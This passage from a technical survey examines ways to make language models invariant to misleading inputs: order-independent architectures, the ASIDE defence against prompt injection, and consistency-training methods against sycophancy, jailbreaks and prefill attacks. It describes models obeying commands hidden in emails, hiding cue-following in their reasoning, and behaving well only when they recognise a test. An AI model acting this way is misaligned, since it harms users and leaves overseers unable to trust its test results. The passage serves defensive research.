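The architecture excludes no consistent reporter. If p obeys the rule and stays strictly between 0 and 1, we can set s(x) = ½ log(p(x)/(1 − p(x))). Then s(¬x) = −s(x), so s(x) − s(¬x) is the log-odds of p(x), and the sigmoid of that difference is p(x). A human simulator therefore fits the architecture as well as a direct translator does, provided the human opinions it reports obey the rule.

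The constraint can hide a contradiction in the network's scores. If the network gives both statements a score of 5, separate sigmoids would output 0.99 for each, and an evaluator would notice the conflict. The constrained model outputs 0.5 for each, as it would if it were unsure. Keeping the raw scores would let a developer catch such cases.

The difference s(x) − s(¬x) is an instance of a general method for giving a function a symmetry, which Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) analyse in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*. The method applies every transformation to the input, reverses its effect on the output, and averages the results. If the transformation is negation and it changes the sign of the score, the average is ½(s(x) − s(¬x)), half the difference used above.

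Elesedy and Zaidi prove that this averaging reduces the expected squared error if the correct function has the symmetry and the transformation leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The reduction equals the average square of what the averaging removes. In the bridge example, averaging replaces the scores 2 and 0.5 with 0.75 and −0.75, so it removes 1.25 from each. If the correct scores are t and −t, the mean squared error falls by 1.25², or about 1.56, whatever t is. It falls by the same amount if t reflects what a person would say rather than what is true, so the gain in accuracy doesn't favour honesty.

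### Ignoring the order of a list

Language models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when someone reorders the options. This matters for alignment partly because developers use language models to judge other models' answers, and a judge may prefer an answer because it comes first.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector. In each layer, the attention mechanism updates a token's vector with a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so information about order has to come from position encodings, which feed each token's place in the text into the computation, and from the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

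McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, change both the position numbers and the attention mask. Suppose a question occupies positions 1 to 8 and several answer options follow. Their method, Set-Based Prompting, starts every option at position 9 and resumes normal numbering after the longest one. The mask stops tokens in one option from drawing on tokens in another, but lets any text after the list draw on all of them. If two options swap places, every token keeps its position number and draws on the same tokens as before, so each attention sum has the same terms and the output is the same. This holds in every layer and for any weights.

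*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) makes similar changes, but also lets tokens in the prompt attend to later ones and trains the model on the new format. The paper shows why attention between the items in a list must be blocked. If all the tokens could attend to each other, the model couldn't distinguish a list containing "Paris is great" and "London is awful" from one containing "Paris is awful" and "London is great", because both have the same words at the same positions. A constraint meant to hide only the order of the facts would then also hide which description belongs to which city.

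The table gives results for Gemma 2B, a small language model, on the science questions of the ARC-Challenge benchmark. Random guessing would score 25%. In the last column, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order.

| Version of Gemma 2B after fine-tuning | Average over orders | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Ordinary model, majority vote over all orders | 58.9% | 58.9% |
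| Ignores the order of all words | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Ignores the order of options, but lets them mix | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Set-LLM | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The ordinary model's average accuracy doesn't show how often its answer changes with the order of the options. Voting across all the orders removes this dependence but takes 24 runs for a question with four options, while Set-LLM takes one. The model that ignores all word order is perfectly consistent but barely more accurate than guessing. Set-LLM gets 42% of the questions wrong, whatever the order of the options.

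Egressy and Stühmer repeated the comparison with five base models and four benchmarks, after some extra training on following instructions. Set-LLM beat the ordinary model in all 20 comparisons under the worst order, and in 18 of them when results were averaged over orders. The guarantee therefore seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all if the model can adapt to it through further training.

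Without training, the effect on accuracy is less predictable. McIlroy-Young and colleagues applied their method to existing models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On one benchmark, every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed within the range of accuracy that reordering already produced. On another, where they tried all 24 orders on some of the models, the Llama 2 models did about as well as they did with a typical order, or better, but Llama 3 did as badly as it did with its worst order. The new format differs from anything in the models' training, which may explain much of the loss. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) found that fine-tuning on the format significantly improved accuracy.

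The guarantee is also easy to lose. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the options raised accuracy, but the numbers put the order back into the text. Rounding can also break the guarantee, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. A computer that keeps three significant digits will calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it adds from the left, and as 101 if it adds from the right. Such differences can build up from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer trained with 16-bit numbers but tested with 32-bit ones, and found no inconsistencies in those tests.

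Someone must also decide which lists have no meaningful order. Order matters in a series of dated medical notes, and in a list of options that includes "both of the above". Where order is irrelevant, an order-invariant judge can't favour an answer for coming first, though it can still favour one for being longer or more flattering.

### Marking instructions and data

A prompt often mixes instructions with material for the model to work on. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a command in that material, such as a line in an email telling the model to forward the user's passwords. An ordinary language model at first represents a word the same way whether it appears in the instructions or the material, so the model has to use context to separate real instructions from hidden commands.

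*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks data tokens directly for the model by rotating their initial vectors by 90 degrees. It splits each vector's coordinates into pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate. An email program, for instance, can mark all emails as data, and nothing an attacker writes in an email can change that.

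Zverev and colleagues then fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, none of which contained attacks. They compared ASIDE with an ordinary architecture whose prompt separated instructions from data with special markers and a written explanation. To test the separation, they inserted unrelated commands into the instructions or the data of 9,160 prompts. A model scores highly if it obeys the commands in the instructions and ignores those in the data. ASIDE raised this score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, and the models' usefulness mostly changed little.

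ASIDE also lowered the average success rate of attacks on four tests with commands hidden in data, from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. Results varied between models, and on the last test the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. When the attacker was the user, ASIDE helped on two tests, helped slightly on a third and made no difference on a fourth.

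The rotation does seem to cause the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected commands the unrotated vectors normally reserved for instructions, the model obeyed them almost twice as often. An earlier method, instructional segment embeddings, adds a learned vector to the data tokens instead of rotating them, and it did not consistently improve separation in the same experiments. With both methods, a probe could perfectly tell instruction tokens from data tokens at the start of the network. In later layers, the probe's accuracy stayed highest for ASIDE but fell to roughly the level of an ordinary model for the earlier method.

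Set-Based Prompting guarantees order-invariance because it removes information about order, which no setting of the weights can then recover. ASIDE instead adds information about roles. Training usually pushes the network somewhat toward using that information, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

A hard constraint would be difficult even to state. A model whose output could not depend on the data couldn't summarise an email, and if it only had to ignore commands in the data, it still couldn't translate an email that contains one. The model should translate the command without obeying it, but no known transformation of the input separates the command's effect as content from its effect as an instruction.

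### Priors on how outputs respond to inputs

A designer who can describe a change in the input but can't build the network's response to it into the architecture can instead add a penalty during training. In *Controlled Direct Effect Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Du, Ross and colleagues let the designer choose a guiding function g(x) that measures some feature of the input. They nudge the input in the direction that increases g the most and measure how the network's output f changes. An invariance prior favours networks whose output stays the same, and a monotonicity prior favours networks whose output doesn't fall. The invariance penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients of f and g, which is zero when a small nudge in that direction leaves f unchanged.

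One of their experiments had an ambiguity like the one between the direct translator and the human simulator. The true function was x³ + y², but the training points came only from a region where a different function, y + z³, gave almost the same values. Adding an invariance penalty made the network much more accurate outside that region.

Du and colleagues also used the method to predict rearrest from records of criminal defendants in Florida. The guiding function was a separate model's prediction of a defendant's race. As they strengthened the penalty, the gaps between Black and white defendants in false positive and false negative rates fell to zero, at first with only a modest loss of accuracy. Monotonicity priors had no significant effect on two other datasets, because networks trained without the priors already satisfied them.

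An equivalent for honesty would need a guiding function for what a human evaluator would conclude. Ideally, making the evidence more persuasive without changing the facts would leave the model's report unchanged. But a person is more likely to think a diamond is safe when it is safe. Changing the input to make a person more likely to think so may therefore change the facts too, in which case an honest report should also change. To penalise only dishonest changes in the report, the designer would need to know which input changes affect the diamond and which affect only its appearance, and ELK is supposed to supply that knowledge.

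### Whether hard constraints survive scale

Many researchers think built-in structure helps only while data and computing power are scarce, because a large enough network can learn the structure for itself. If so, hard constraints might not last in the largest models, since developers tend to drop whatever slows them down.

Elesedy and Zaidi's theory gives this view some support. They consider a linear model with d inputs, fitted by least squares to n examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the correct function has a symmetry and n is greater than d + 1, enforcing the symmetry reduces the expected error by

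σ² × dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of independent directions in the space of linear models that the symmetry rules out. Suppose the output should not depend on the order of 10 inputs. The model must then give all of them the same weight, which leaves one free direction out of 10, so dim A is 9. With σ² = 1, the benefit is 1 for 20 examples, 0.09 for 110 and 0.009 for 1,010. It never reaches zero, but with enough data it becomes too small to matter for accuracy. The formula is exact only for linear models with normally distributed inputs, so it is at best suggestive for neural networks.

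Image recognition also has a mixed record, because practical convolutional networks are often not exactly invariant. Many include steps that keep only some of the values to save computation. The edge filter from the first section produced 0, 3, 0, −3, 0, 0, 0 for a bump and 0, 0, 3, 0, −3, 0, 0 for the same bump one place to the right. Keeping every second value, starting with the first, gives 0, 0, 0, 0 for the original bump and 0, 3, −3, 0 for the shifted one, so whether the bump appears in the output depends on its position. A symmetry holds for the whole network only if every step preserves it.

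Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and have far fewer built-in assumptions about space, can match or beat convolutional networks when trained on enough images. But making a model larger doesn't reliably give it a symmetry that wasn't built in. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) measured how predictably the internal representations of image models respond to changes such as shifts in brightness or hue. On one of its two measures, larger versions of two model families did worse, and vision transformers showed no consistent trend with size.

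Some developers have removed built-in symmetry. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) cites as an example AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Its developers found no benefit from an equivariant architecture and relied on data augmentation instead.

Brehmer and colleagues tested the question more directly by training transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. Rotating, reflecting or moving the whole scene should do the same to the answer, and only one of the two designs they compared had this symmetry built in. Both designs ignored the order of their input tokens, so even the less constrained one had one built-in symmetry.

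With limited data, the equivariant transformer did much better than the ordinary one. Data augmentation closed the gap when the ordinary transformer trained on the examples thousands of times. When data was practically unlimited and both designs had the same computing budget, the equivariant one still had about half the error. This ratio was roughly constant for budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The largest language models of the time used about a million times more. Ordinary transformers also often run more efficiently on existing hardware, which the count of operations doesn't reflect.

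Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found results more favourable to built-in symmetry. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. For each architecture, the error fell in proportion to C^−γ, where C is the computing budget. A larger γ means that additional computing power helps more.

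| Architecture | γ | Fall in error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.14 | 28% |
| Equivariant, using simple vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| Built from distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.26 | 44% |
| Equivariant, using more complex geometric features | 0.40 | 60% |

On these figures, the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale, whereas Brehmer and colleagues found it roughly constant. The two teams studied different problems, so both may be right. But symmetry alone can't explain the differences in the table, because the last three architectures all have rotational symmetry built in, and γ still more than doubles from the second row to the fourth. Those architectures also differ in how much geometric detail they can represent, which probably explains some of the improvement.

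Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a soft constraint. They trained the unconstrained network on five randomly rotated copies of each example, with correspondingly rotated answers. This took six times as much compute per training example and left γ unchanged, whereas the hard constraint had improved the scaling on this task. They tested only one soft constraint, and another might do better.

All of these comparisons concern average error, but for alignment the worst case often matters more. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly in each of 24 orders, independently of the others. It then has only a 79% chance of answering correctly in all 24. Real errors are not independent, but someone who wants a wrong answer can search for an order that produces one, just as someone can search for a phrasing that gets past a model's safety training. More data can raise the 99%, but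 it can't show that no failures remain among untested inputs.

Training for a symmetry directly may not close this gap either. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested whether image models respond consistently when individual objects grow or shrink. Data augmentation made the responses more consistent but not reliably so, even with an added penalty for inconsistency.

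Built-in guarantees can also make a model perform worse under the conditions it was trained for. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) compares two versions of a learned method for drawing samples from probability distributions. The version with built-in scale equivariance generally did better on distributions unlike those in training, but somewhat worse on familiar ones. The paper suggests that the other version had learned the typical scale of the training problems, which helps until the scale changes. Developers of language models may face a similar choice, and the unconstrained version would score better on ordinary benchmarks.

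The evidence on scale therefore gives no strong reason to abandon hard constraints, at least where the symmetry is exact. The greater obstacle for alignment, described in the first section, is that few of the properties people want are exact symmetries. A designer can hide the order of a list from the network because they know where each item begins and ends. But a user's opinion usually comes mixed with facts the model needs, so the network has to receive both, and whether it ignores the opinion depends on training.

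## Training a model to answer as if a misleading cue were absent

If the architecture can't separate a user's opinion from the facts in a prompt, a developer can still train the model to answer as it would have without the opinion. Consistency training pairs a clean prompt with a copy that includes a cue, such as "I think the answer is C", and penalises the model for responding to the two differently. This is a soft constraint, so it doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to prompts outside training. But it doesn't require correct answers or people to rate responses, because the model's own answer to the clean prompt is the target.

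### Consistency regularisation

The idea comes from image recognition, where labels are expensive and unlabelled pictures are cheap. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, passed each picture through a convolutional network several times. Each pass could crop or rotate the picture at random, or switch off random parts of the network. They then added a loss for disagreement between passes,

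Σ ‖f(Tⱼx) − f(Tₖx)‖², summed over all pairs of passes j and k,

where Tⱼ is the random change on pass j and f gives the network's probability for each class. The correct class doesn't appear in this loss, so it works on unlabelled pictures. With only 100 labelled examples of handwritten digits, and random changes only inside the network, the loss cut the error rate from 5.44% to 0.76%.

A network can also bring this loss to zero by making the same prediction for every picture. Sajjadi and colleagues added a second loss that pushes each prediction towards a single class, but a network that classifies every picture as a 7 minimises both losses. Only the loss on the labelled examples depends on whether the predictions are correct.

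Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, applied the method to text as well. They paraphrased film reviews by translating them into French and back. Training moves the network's prediction for the paraphrase towards the prediction that a fixed copy of the network makes for the original. With 20 labelled reviews, the network's error rate in classifying reviews as positive or negative was 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

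Xie and colleagues also explain why the choice of transformation matters. Put two texts in the same group if paraphrasing can turn one into the other. In the ideal case, a single label then settles the whole group. If group i contains a share Pᵢ of all texts, and people label m texts at random, the chance that a new text belongs to a group without any label is

Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ.

With two equal groups and five labels, this is 3%. If the paraphrases are less varied and leave ten equal groups, it is 59%.

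Consistency therefore spreads a label from one input to others, whether the label is right or wrong. The language-model versions below use the model's own answer to the clean prompt instead of human labels.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own clean answers

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the basic method, known as BCT. It has three steps:

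1. Give the model a clean prompt and record its response, including any step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add a cue that points to an answer option chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response when it gets the cued prompt.

Suppose the question is what inflation does to savings, and the options include "forces households to save more" (C) and "discourages savings" (D). On the clean prompt, the model reasons that money in the bank loses value and answers D. This response is recorded as y. The cued prompt, x′, adds "The answer is C". BCT minimises −log π(y | x′), where π is the probability the model assigns. Ignoring the reasoning, if the model gives D a probability of 0.6 after the cued prompt, the loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. At a probability of 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05.

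The cue points to a random option, so it is sometimes right, and the model doesn't learn that a suggested answer must be wrong. The recorded response may also be wrong. If the model believes that inflation forces people to save, BCT trains it to keep answering C even when a user correctly suggests D.

This makes BCT closer to training for honesty than for truthfulness. In their benchmark, Ren and colleagues treat a model's neutral answers as its beliefs, and BCT trains the model to give those same answers under pressure. This produces honesty only if the neutral answers are honest, because a model that misreports its beliefs without pressure learns to misreport them under pressure too. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training can amplify existing sycophancy.

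Chua and colleagues tested BCT on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023. They used only one kind of cue in training, a suggested answer, with 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, and added 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. As a control, they gave another copy the same amount of training on its own answers to clean prompts. They tested both on new sets of questions with nine kinds of cue, always pointing to a wrong answer. Most rows of the table show how much more often the model chose that answer with the cue than without it. The rows for "Are you sure?" and for option order show how often it changed its answer.

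| Cue | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Conversation already contains a wrong answer from the model | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| A black square marks the right answer in the examples but a wrong one in the question | 52% | 34% | 21% |
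| Examples suggest judging a bet by its outcome | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the effects of untrained cues fell by an average of 37%. The control accounts for about a third of the reduction on untrained cues, so some of the improvement came from further training alone. Varying the wording of the training cue helped, as the theory of Xie and colleagues would suggest. The main experiment used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, and with a single wording the average reduction on untrained cues was only 20%.

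Before BCT, 27.2% of the model's responses on one benchmark argued coherently for the wrong answer that the cue suggested. After BCT, 15.1% did. A reviewer who can't check the facts might accept such an argument, but BCT doesn't need anyone to judge it.

The model did not become consistent in general, though. Chua and colleagues asked it ten paraphrases of each question and measured the entropy of its answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. The original model scored 1.01 bits, and both the BCT model and the control scored 1.10. BCT also changed the model's sensitivity to option order no more than the control did. It can't train on that cue directly, because the options in a prompt always have some order, so there is no clean prompt to use, whereas the order-invariant architectures in the previous section don't need one.

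The training did little harm on most tests. Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control did slightly worse. But on tasks where the right response is to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests that the model had learned to discount what users write even when the task depends on it.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that BCT also works on other kinds of failure. A model that reads a series of harmless biographical facts about Hitler may start to answer as Hitler. The researchers trained Gemma-3-27B on 200 prompts of this kind, with its ordinary answers as targets, and it stopped adopting any of the 44 personas they tried, 43 of which were not in the training data. BCT also eliminated the effect of prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a compliant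 answer and lets the model continue. It nearly eliminated the model's distressed replies after users had repeatedly rejected its work.

### Scoring answers to the cued prompt

BCT records its target responses once, before training, so the model never trains on the text it produces when a cue misleads it. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this makes the model memorise surface features of the training examples. In their alternative, OPCT, the model being trained (the student) writes its own answer to the cued prompt. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) receives the clean prompt and scores each token of the student's answer by how likely the teacher was to produce it next.

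For the token yₜ, with x as the clean prompt and x′ as the cued one, the score is

δₜ = log π(yₜ | x′, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens),

where π is the student's probability and π₀ is the teacher's. Averaged over the tokens the student might write, this is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from student to teacher. It is zero if the two assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. "Reverse" means that the average uses the student's probabilities. BCT in effect uses the teacher's, since its targets are samples from the original model.

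In the savings example, suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.4 to C and 0.6 to D, while the teacher, which isn't given the cue, assigns 0.05 and 0.95. If the student writes C, the score is ln(0.4/0.05) = 2.08, and training makes C less likely. If it writes D, the score is ln(0.6/0.95) = −0.46, and training makes D more likely. The divergence is 0.4 × 2.08 − 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.56.

OPCT adapts on-policy distillation, a way of transferring skills from one model to another. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the method matched the results of reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the usual implementation, a form of reinforcement learning that uses the teacher's score for each token as the reward. This makes it hard to distinguish imposing an invariance from rewarding behaviour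 in OPCT.

Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b on 14,222 pairs of questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion, and tested them on 6,000 others. On average, the original models gave the suggested answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% after BCT-style fine-tuning and 8.1% after OPCT. Most of that 8.1% seems to be ordinary error, since the OPCT-trained models chose the suggested answer only 1 to 3 percentage points more often with the suggestion than without it.

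A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in a story or other framing to get past a model's refusals, so the clean prompt is the plain request. Both methods worked almost perfectly against a fixed set of 100 jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Models trained with OPCT resisted the attacker in about 99% of cases. BCT's average is 87% in the paper's abstract but about 95% in its results section, and the higher figure fits the results for individual models better. BCT did worst on Qwen3-4B, where the attacker succeeded in 12% of cases, compared with none for OPCT.

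The methods differed more in their effect on capabilities. Fine-tuning against sycophancy lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 percentage points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original. BCT against jailbreaks reduced the same model to single-digit accuracy on all three, while OPCT preserved much more of its ability. Han and colleagues seem to have fine-tuned on the cued prompts alone, without the ordinary instructions that Chua and colleagues mixed in to prevent such losses, so a better BCT recipe might have narrowed the gap. OPCT was slower and more expensive, however. Three training runs against sycophancy took about 48 hours and cost $50, compared with 2.5 hours and $9 for six fine-tuning runs.

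Han and colleagues apply the method to two kinds of failure. Sycophancy and jailbreaks are failures of invariance, in which extra text changes an answer that it shouldn't. In what they call failures of compression, a model's answer leaves out relevant information that the model has learned. For instance, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher's prompt includes a warning that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the student's prompt contains only the question. Training moves the student towards answering as if its prompt included the warning. On hazards from areas not covered in training, OPCT beat fine-tuning for two of three models and matched it for the third, though Llama-3.1-8B became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests.

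Compression trains the model to behave without some text as it would if the text were there. This isn't an invariance in the sense of the first section, because the warning should change the answer. In principle, a developer could use compression to train honesty by giving the teacher a prompt that makes it honest. But OPCT can only teach what the teacher already does, and the developer would have to know that the prompt works on questions whose answers nobody can check.

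### Matching only the rate of an outcome

BCT trains the model to reproduce its whole response to a clean prompt, and that response never mentions a cue. Suppose a model writes "The user is confident it's C, so I'll go with C." Deferring to the user is a bad way to answer a factual question, but the sentence discloses why the model chose C. BCT penalises mentioning the user's confidence as well as deferring to it, so the model might learn to stop following the cue or to stop mentioning it.

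In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the second. They used BCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to resist arguments for a wrong answer, then tested them with six kinds of cue on much harder questions. When adding a cue had switched a model to the suggested answer, they checked whether the response mentioned the cue at all. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often, both for the kind used in training and on average for the others. Control models trained only on clean prompts did not show this drop.

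This measure can fall even if the model remains as candid as before, because it includes switches that the cue didn't cause. A model samples its answers, so some switches happen by chance. Suppose a cue causes 20 switches, the model mentions it in 16 of them, and another 5 switches happen by chance with no mention. The model then mentions the cue in 16 of 25 cases, or 64%. If training cuts the switches caused by the cue to 5, the model mentions it in 4 of them, and the 5 chance switches remain, the figure falls to 4 of 10, or 40%. This can't explain everything Imran and colleagues found, because for gpt-oss-20b, mentions of the untrained cues fell even though BCT did not significantly reduce switching on them.

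This problem was hard to see in the original BCT work because GPT-3.5 hardly ever mentioned cues in the first place. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that followed a cue and found references to the cue for only two of the nine kinds of cue. OPCT probably has the same problem, because a teacher given only the clean prompt will assign a very low probability to any reference to the user's opinion, and so give it a bad score.

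To avoid this, Imran and colleagues propose rate-matching consistency training, or RMCT, which looks only at the final answer. It samples many responses to each prompt. Let p be the share of responses to the cued prompt that choose the suggested option, and q the share for the clean prompt. Each response to the cued prompt then earns the reward

r = −(p − q)(c − p),

where c is 1 if that response chose the suggested option and 0 if it did not. With the figures from the savings example, p is 0.40 and q is 0.05. A response that chooses C earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that chooses another option earns −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning therefore makes C less common. As p approaches q the rewards shrink, and when the rates are equal every response earns zero. At no point does the reward depend on whether the response mentions the cue.

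On the trained cue, BCT reduced switching more than RMCT did. On the untrained cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama, and RMCT did better for gpt-oss-20b. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue in either model, though gpt-oss-20b did mention the trained cue less. Imran and colleagues warn that rewarding only outcomes can still make a model mention cues less. If most responses that mention a cue also follow it, a penalty on following it will also discourage mentioning it.

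RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. It worked with 64 questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000. But RMCT sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in total. That is four times the 4,096 examples BCT used.

RMCT complicates the contrast between building in a property and learning it from reward, because it is reinforcement learning. The remaining difference is that its reward depends only on a comparison of the model's behaviour in two situations, not on anyone's judgement of whether an answer is true or good. This removes one source of dishonesty, the incentive to say what an evaluator wants to hear, but the model can still find an unintended way to earn the reward. A model that answers D to every question gives each answer at the same rate with and without a cue, just as Sajjadi and colleagues' network could satisfy its consistency loss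 by giving every picture the same label.

Something like this may have happened in a later comparison, whose first author also worked on RMCT. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with both methods on the same data. RMCT did better than BCT on untrained cues in both models. But the Gemma model trained with RMCT answered D to 54% of clean questions, and a model that strongly prefers D will resist most cues for A, B or C. Once Gupta and colleagues allowed for this, RMCT's advantage largely disappeared on Gemma but remained on Llama. The training also weakens the effect of correct suggestions, which is the problem their title refers to.

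*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce political bias by training a model to treat matching requests about opposing sides alike, such as requests to criticise socialism and to criticise capitalism. Another language model compares each response with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and gives the highest score to responses midway between them. A second score rewards helpfulness, because a model could otherwise be even-handed by hedging about everything. The method raised Qwen3-14B's score for balanced framing from 20.9% to 61.5% and for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The goal is a symmetry, but the training uses ordinary reward from a judge model, whose scores determine what counts as balanced.

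### Behaving alike in tests and in deployment

A test is useless if a model behaves well only when it recognises the test. The post *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* proposes training a model on openly hypothetical scenarios, then using consistency training to get the same behaviour in realistic ones. A reader's reply warns that BCT would teach the model to notice that it is in a test and to produce reasoning that looks as if it hadn't. Developers would then lose one of their best signs that a model is behaving well because it is being tested. The reply suggests applying reinforcement learning to the final action alone, as RMCT does.

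RMCT's developers have since argued for using it this way, to bring a model's behaviour in tests closer to its behaviour in deployment-like situations. Suppose a model leaks confidential data in 10% of realistic tasks but in only 2% of obvious tests. Training would raise the rate in tests to 10%. The tests would then show the true rate, and ordinary safety training could bring it down.

RMCT suits this problem better than BCT because it doesn't need two prompts that differ only by a removable piece of text. As the first section explained, nobody can list all the features that reveal a test. But a developer using RMCT can gather many versions of a task that vary in how much they look like tests, and train the model towards equal rates across them. This only works if the model mistakes some of the versions for real tasks. If it recognises all of them as tests, it behaves equally well on all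 of them, so p equals q and every reward is zero. Another reader of the post on Claude Opus 4.5 raised this objection to consistency training in general.

The developers of RMCT also warn that a model may learn to look consistent only where someone checks for consistency. Models behave differently in tests because some part of their training rewarded it. Consistency training counteracts that incentive but doesn't remove it, so a model can satisfy both by being consistent on prompts that resemble consistency training and behaving as before elsewhere. It would then pass every consistency check, and the people testing it would trust their other tests more than they should. RMCT's developers therefore don't yet recommend making the method part of standard training. They suggest keeping a consistency-trained copy alongside the main model and looking for tests on which the two behave differently,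 since the main model may have recognised those as tests.

*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* instead instils the prior through training data. It fine-tunes models on synthetic documents about AI systems that help evaluators form accurate beliefs about the systems' behaviour in deployment. In several experiments, this closed 70% to 100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment. The aim is for the model to behave in tests as it would in deployment, even when it detects the test, so that developers don't have to disguise their tests.

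## Matching a model's internal activations across prompts

The methods in the previous section compare what a model writes with and without a cue. A model could pass that comparison while its internal computation still responds to the cue, so some researchers have tried to train the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts. This is closer to what a convolution does, though training encourages the match without guaranteeing it.

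### Patching and activation consistency training

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea with activation patching, which requires no training. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, and these vectors make up the residual stream. Activation patching saves the vectors from a run on the clean prompt, then overwrites the vectors in a run on the cued prompt with the saved ones.

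The test used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, each accompanied by a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The ordinary model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Patching one layer raised this to 65%, and patching every layer raised it to 86%. A cue can influence the answer through any layer, so when only one is patched, it can still act through the others.

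A score of 86% is about as high as this measure can go. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of the questions right without a cue. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it picks each one 13% of the time, so a model that ignored the cue would avoid the suggested wrong answer about 87% of the time.

Patching needs a clean copy of the prompt, which a developer doesn't have for a real user's message. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained the network to produce the patched activations by itself, a method they call activation consistency training, or ACT. It minimises

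‖hₜₗ(x′; θ) − sg(hₜₗ(x; θ₀))‖², averaged over tokens t and layers l,

where h is the residual-stream vector, x is the clean prompt and x′ the cued one, θ stands for the current weights and θ₀ for the weights before training. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the clean vector as a constant. If that vector is (2, 1) and the cued one is (5, −3), the loss is 3² + 4² = 25, and training can lower it only by moving the cued vector. With a movable target, the network could also reach zero loss by producing the same activations for every prompt.

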